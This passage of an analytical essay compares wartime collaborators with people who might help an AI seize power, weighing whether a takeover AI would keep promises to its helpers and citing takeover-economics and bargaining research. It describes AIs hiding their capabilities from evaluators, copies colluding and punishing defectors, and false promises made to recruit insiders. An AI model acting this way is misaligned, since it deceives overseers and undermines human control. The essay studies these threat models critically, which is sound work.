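Quisling was to get an independent Norway once Germany had won and no longer needed him. People whom an AI promised a good life after a takeover would be in the same position, so they should ask what the AI could give them beforehand.

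An AI might agree to pay first, because it cannot seize work that nobody has done yet. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) makes this argument with a model adapted from research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. In the model, people produce only enough to live on, so a superintelligence has little to steal. It can then ignore them or pay in advance for goods they will make later. Suppose the later goods are worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6. The AI pays in advance if it values a delivery in the next period at least 60 percent as much as an immediate one.

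An employee who could disable a monitor might demand payment first for the same reason. But Thompson's model ends when the goods change hands, and an AI that later became dominant could easily take back shares, land or an office, though not medical treatment already given. Similarly, in France, the prisoners Germany released under Laval's exchange did get home, but the cut in occupation costs lasted only nineteen months. Advance payment also cannot cover safety after the takeover, which many helpers might want most.

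The inference fails if the AI would still need its helpers after winning. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that an AI might kill fewer people partly to keep human allies for a transitional period. That motive would protect helpers only until the transition ended.

Helpers might not know how close an AI is to dominance. Collaborators could follow the German advance on a map, but an AI can hide its abilities. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people who would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable. In this model, a highly capable AI has reason to appear weaker than it is, whether or not it shares human aims, unless evaluators are likely enough to catch it.

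Hitler's reluctance to promise anything is a poor guide to how an AI would behave. He worried that a promise might leak to another partner or restrict him later. An AI would also have to worry about leaks before a takeover, since its developers may read its conversations. But if it expected nobody to hold it to its word afterwards, it could offer the same post to a thousand people separately. Its helpers might get much clearer promises than Mussert did but learn less from them about what the AI intended to do.

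### Final aims that leave no room for helpers

Germany kept to the terms of the prisoner exchange, but this gave Laval no evidence that it would grant France a good peace. Similarly, if an AI's final aims conflict with what its helpers want, its honesty in small matters is little evidence that it will deliver the main reward.

Mohseni calculates how much an AI would have to care about people to leave them as well off as they were before AI. In the model, human welfare has a weight between 0 and 1 in the AI's decisions, and the AI's own goal has the remaining weight. If the AI no longer needs people and has all the bargaining power, the weight on human welfare must exceed *k*/(*k* + *h*). Here *k* is how much one more unit of resources would advance the AI's goal, and *h* is how much that unit would benefit people once they are back at their old standard of living. If *k* equals *h*, the weight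 must exceed 0.5. If *k* is 9 times *h*, it must exceed 0.9, and if *k* is 999 times *h*, it must exceed 0.999.

The requirement approaches 1 only if *k* keeps growing relative to *h* as the AI becomes more capable. An AI whose goal is easier to satisfy could provide for people while caring less about them. Paying a few helpers should require less care than restoring everyone's standard of living, because the first resources a person receives usually do the most good.

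Hitler refused statehood because he wanted to control the territory himself, whereas many rewards would take almost nothing from a dominant AI. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might use about a trillionth of those resources. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* likewise estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone.

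MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that an AI does not have a reason to give something up just because it would lose little by doing so. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting all the rest would lose very little by leaving Earth its share. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, which he could easily afford to give a stranger but won't necessarily give.

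The racial comparison is weakest for an AI that is indifferent to people. The Nazis had plans for who should live where, and Hitler could not have let Bandera have a state without giving up one of those plans. An indifferent AI would have no such plans, but it would also have no wish to reward anyone. Its helpers would be more like the Slovaks and Croats, whose states took nothing Hitler wanted to keep. Mohseni accepts that an AI able to get what it wants without taking anything from people could leave them alone. But an indifferent AI could still make people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

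How much the helpers want also matters. A comfortable life would be a small request, but governing a country, as Mussert hoped to do, would require the AI to give up some of the control it had just seized. Redwood Research notes that an AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive in a shelter after destroying the biosphere, but few helpers would consider that a reward.

### Which AI would have to pay?

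In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI speed up a slow internet connection. The AI starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody acknowledges the one that approved the change. Someone who helped an AI in return for a reward could likewise find that the AI that promised it no longer exists, or that nobody acknowledges it.

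When an AI makes a promise, it is unclear what "I" refers to. *The Artificial Self* lists possibilities including a single conversation, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a persona, a line of successive models and all the copies running at once. A user can sometimes roll a conversation back to an earlier point, and other copies may not remember the conversation at all. One copy could therefore promise, in good faith, something it would never control, much as Abetz promised concessions to Darlan. Helpers should ask which system will control the money or the machines when the reward is due.

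However, copies of one model might coordinate far better than German agencies did. They would start with much the same aims and have no careers to advance at each other's expense. Goldstein suggests that AIs could make collective decisions through online polls, pool their money and use cyberattacks to punish members that broke ranks. With such coordination, one copy's promise could bind them all if they wanted to keep their word. But if they did not, a disappointed helper would have no rival office to appeal to, whereas Quisling had one in 1940.

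Whether one copy of an AI is willing to honour another's promise may depend on what it considers itself to be. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different scale of identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal, and that different models tend towards different identities. The experiment in *models differ in identity propensities* assigns a model one of seven identities and asks it to rate a switch to the others. A model that identified with its whole family of models might feel bound by an earlier version's promise, whereas one that identified with a single conversation would have less reason to.

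Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution, an "algorithmic corporation" that people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and make contracts, and a secure digital certificate would show which actions were its own, so lawful business partners would know whom to sue. Someone who helped an AI seize power would gain nothing from such a corporation, because courts would not enforce a contract to help with a takeover beforehand and could not enforce it afterwards.

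Competition between versions of the AI creates another difficulty, because a version that keeps its promises to people has fewer resources left than one that cheats them. In Mohseni's model, versions with more resources spread faster, so cheats take over unless their expected punishment is larger than what honest versions give away. Suppose that honest versions give people 5 percent of their resources and that monitors confiscate 20 percent of a caught cheat's resources. If they catch half the cheats, the expected loss from cheating is 10 percent and cheating dies out. If they catch only one in five, the expected loss is 4 percent and cheating spreads. Much less policing would be needed if honest versions gave people only a billionth of their resources, but after a takeover only AIs could do that policing.

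### Helpers whom machines can replace

Germany left France a government because it needed French officials to run the country. An AI would also have a reason to treat people well while it needed their labour, factories and power stations.

Mohseni identifies two sources of leverage that people could have over an AI that doesn't care about them. One is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without their cooperation, and the other is the fraction they could destroy if the two sides failed to agree. Both sides could accept a settlement that leaves people as well off as before only if these fractions add up to more than the share of resources people need for that. Suppose people need 20 percent, which would also be enough to keep them working. If the AI would lose 30 percent without their cooperation and another 10 percent in a conflict, such a settlement is possible. If machines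 cut those figures to 5 and 2 percent, it would not be.

Individual helpers would usually have less leverage than humanity as a whole. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. The rival fascist parties in Paris were in roughly this position, and a thousand employees who could all copy the same file would be too. Someone who controlled the only factory for a vital chip could ask for more, unless the AI could build another factory or take that one by force.

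Thompson is more optimistic about what a dominant AI would do. Taking everything from people once would discourage them from producing more, so a patient superintelligence would tax them instead. Suppose it could take either 10 this year and 2 in every later year, or 6 every year. It would choose the steady 6 if it valued income next year more than half as much as the same income this year. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient. If so, it might treat people better than Germany treated France, where demands rose as Germany put everything into the war. But taxing people moderately is not the same as rewarding them, and Thompson accepts that the same incentives could sustain slavery.

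Thompson's argument also holds only if people produce something that the AI cannot get elsewhere with fewer resources. Thompson argues that even if a superintelligence were better than people at everything, it might leave routine work to them and use its computing power for harder problems. MIRI objects that this would not guarantee people a living, because their work might be worth less than the resources they need to survive. Horses could still pull loads after cars arrived, but it was not always worth feeding them. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

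An AI's helpers would probably be in a weaker position than those in the German cases. Germany needed more foreign workers as the war went on, and it had to spare guards to control them. An AI would probably need fewer people as its machines improved, and it could watch them using fewer resources.

### The worked example with an AI's numbers

In the earlier formula, a strong party keeps a promise when what it gives up by doing so, *C*, is less than the value of the future service that depends on goodwill, (*s* − *f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). An AI might also have reasons to keep a promise that are unrelated to future service, such as slight care for its helpers or a habit of honesty from training. If it places a value *v* on keeping the promise for those reasons, it keeps the promise when *C* is less than (*s* − *f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) + *v*.

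The figures below are fractions of all the resources the AI could ever reach. For a modest reward, the examples use a billionth, which is Redwood Research's upper estimate for keeping people alive. For a smaller reward, they use Redwood's figure of a trillionth. The other numbers are invented. In the first case, willing service is worth 0.001 a year, and each year the AI has a 0.8 chance of needing it for another year, so the future service is worth 0.001 × 0.8/0.2, or 0.004.

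| The AI's situation | Value of future service | Value of paying for its own sake (*v*) | Cost of the reward (*C*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still needs its helpers | 4 thousandths | 0 | 1 billionth | Pays |
| Dominant and indifferent | 0 | 0 | 1 billionth | Does not pay |
| Dominant and indifferent, with a cheaper reward | 0 | 0 | 1 trillionth | Does not pay |
| Dominant, cares slightly | 0 | 1 millionth | 1 billionth | Pays |
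| Dominant, cares slightly, but is in a hurry | 0 | 1 millionth | 10 millionths | Does not pay |
| Dominant, cares slightly, but helpers want a hundredth of everything | 0 | 1 millionth | 1 hundredth | Does not pay |

Making the reward smaller has no effect on an indifferent AI, because even a trillionth of its resources is more than it would gain by giving the reward. An AI that cared slightly would give a modest reward, with exceptions that Redwood Research describes. An impatient AI, or one of several AIs racing to expand, might lose far more than a billionth from a month's delay. An AI might also never get around to something that mattered so little to it, as often happens in human organizations.

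Before a takeover, the AI would benefit from giving insiders a modest reward if that were the only way to get their help. If their help raised its chance of success by one percentage point, that help would be worth a hundredth of everything, which is ten million times a reward of one billionth. But *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI with inhuman aims would gain nothing by keeping its promise, because people who cannot spot a false promise treat honest and dishonest AIs alike.

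The result therefore depends mainly on whether the AI cares at all. In what it calls low-effort notes on a speculative subject, Redwood Research guesses that an AI that had taken over would be about 85 percent likely to have some small motivation to keep people alive. This motivation might come from its own preferences, or from a trade with aliens or other powerful beings who cared about humans. Redwood puts the chance that the motivation would exist and be enough to protect people from industrial expansion at about 70 percent. It still expects about half of all people to die, partly because the AI might kill many of them to take over. A commenter on the post puts the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. These guesses are about survival, and an AI could keep everyone alive without giving its helpers anything extra.

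### Verifiable promises, training and the lack of a record

Hitler could not have proved to Quisling that he would keep his word. An AI might be able to, because its developers can read and change all the computations behind its behaviour. *The Artificial Self* suggests that this access could one day make an AI's commitments more credible than a person's. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives examples of how AIs might commit themselves, such as developing tools that let others verify a commitment, or leaving later bargaining decisions to a successor.

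The necessary tools do not yet exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how countries with powerful AI could reassure others, treats checking claims about AI systems as an unsolved technical problem. It adds that training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour developers intend. An AI could offer tools, but *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people would not know whether they worked. People secretly conspiring with an AI could also hardly ask its developer to inspect it.

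Mohseni argues that commitments are most likely to work if people secure them while they can still halt the AI, because the terms will reflect each side's power at that moment. If another AI is to enforce the commitment later, people have to trust that AI instead.

Collaborators could do almost nothing about Hitler's character, whereas developers partly shape an AI's character and could train it to keep promises. But an AI that tried to seize power would already have departed from what its developers wanted. The person who gave the 10 to 15 percent estimate argues that making an AI genuinely care about people would require alignment to go very well, in which case it probably would not take over. This is a good but inconclusive reason to doubt that training in honesty would survive in an AI that sought power. Training can fail in one respect and succeed in another, so an AI could want power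 and still dislike breaking its word.

An AI has no history of rule by which people can judge it. Goldstein observes that human enemies have often fought before, whereas people and AIs will have no record of war with each other until they fight a first one. By June 1940, fifteen months after Hitler promised the Czechs autonomy, French ministers could look at how he had treated them. But such a record is useful only if the ruler has not changed. People in Kaunas and Lviv who remembered the Germans of 1918 discovered this in 1941. An AI's helpers would have to judge it by how it behaved while people could still shut it down, and it might be a very different system by the time it ruled.
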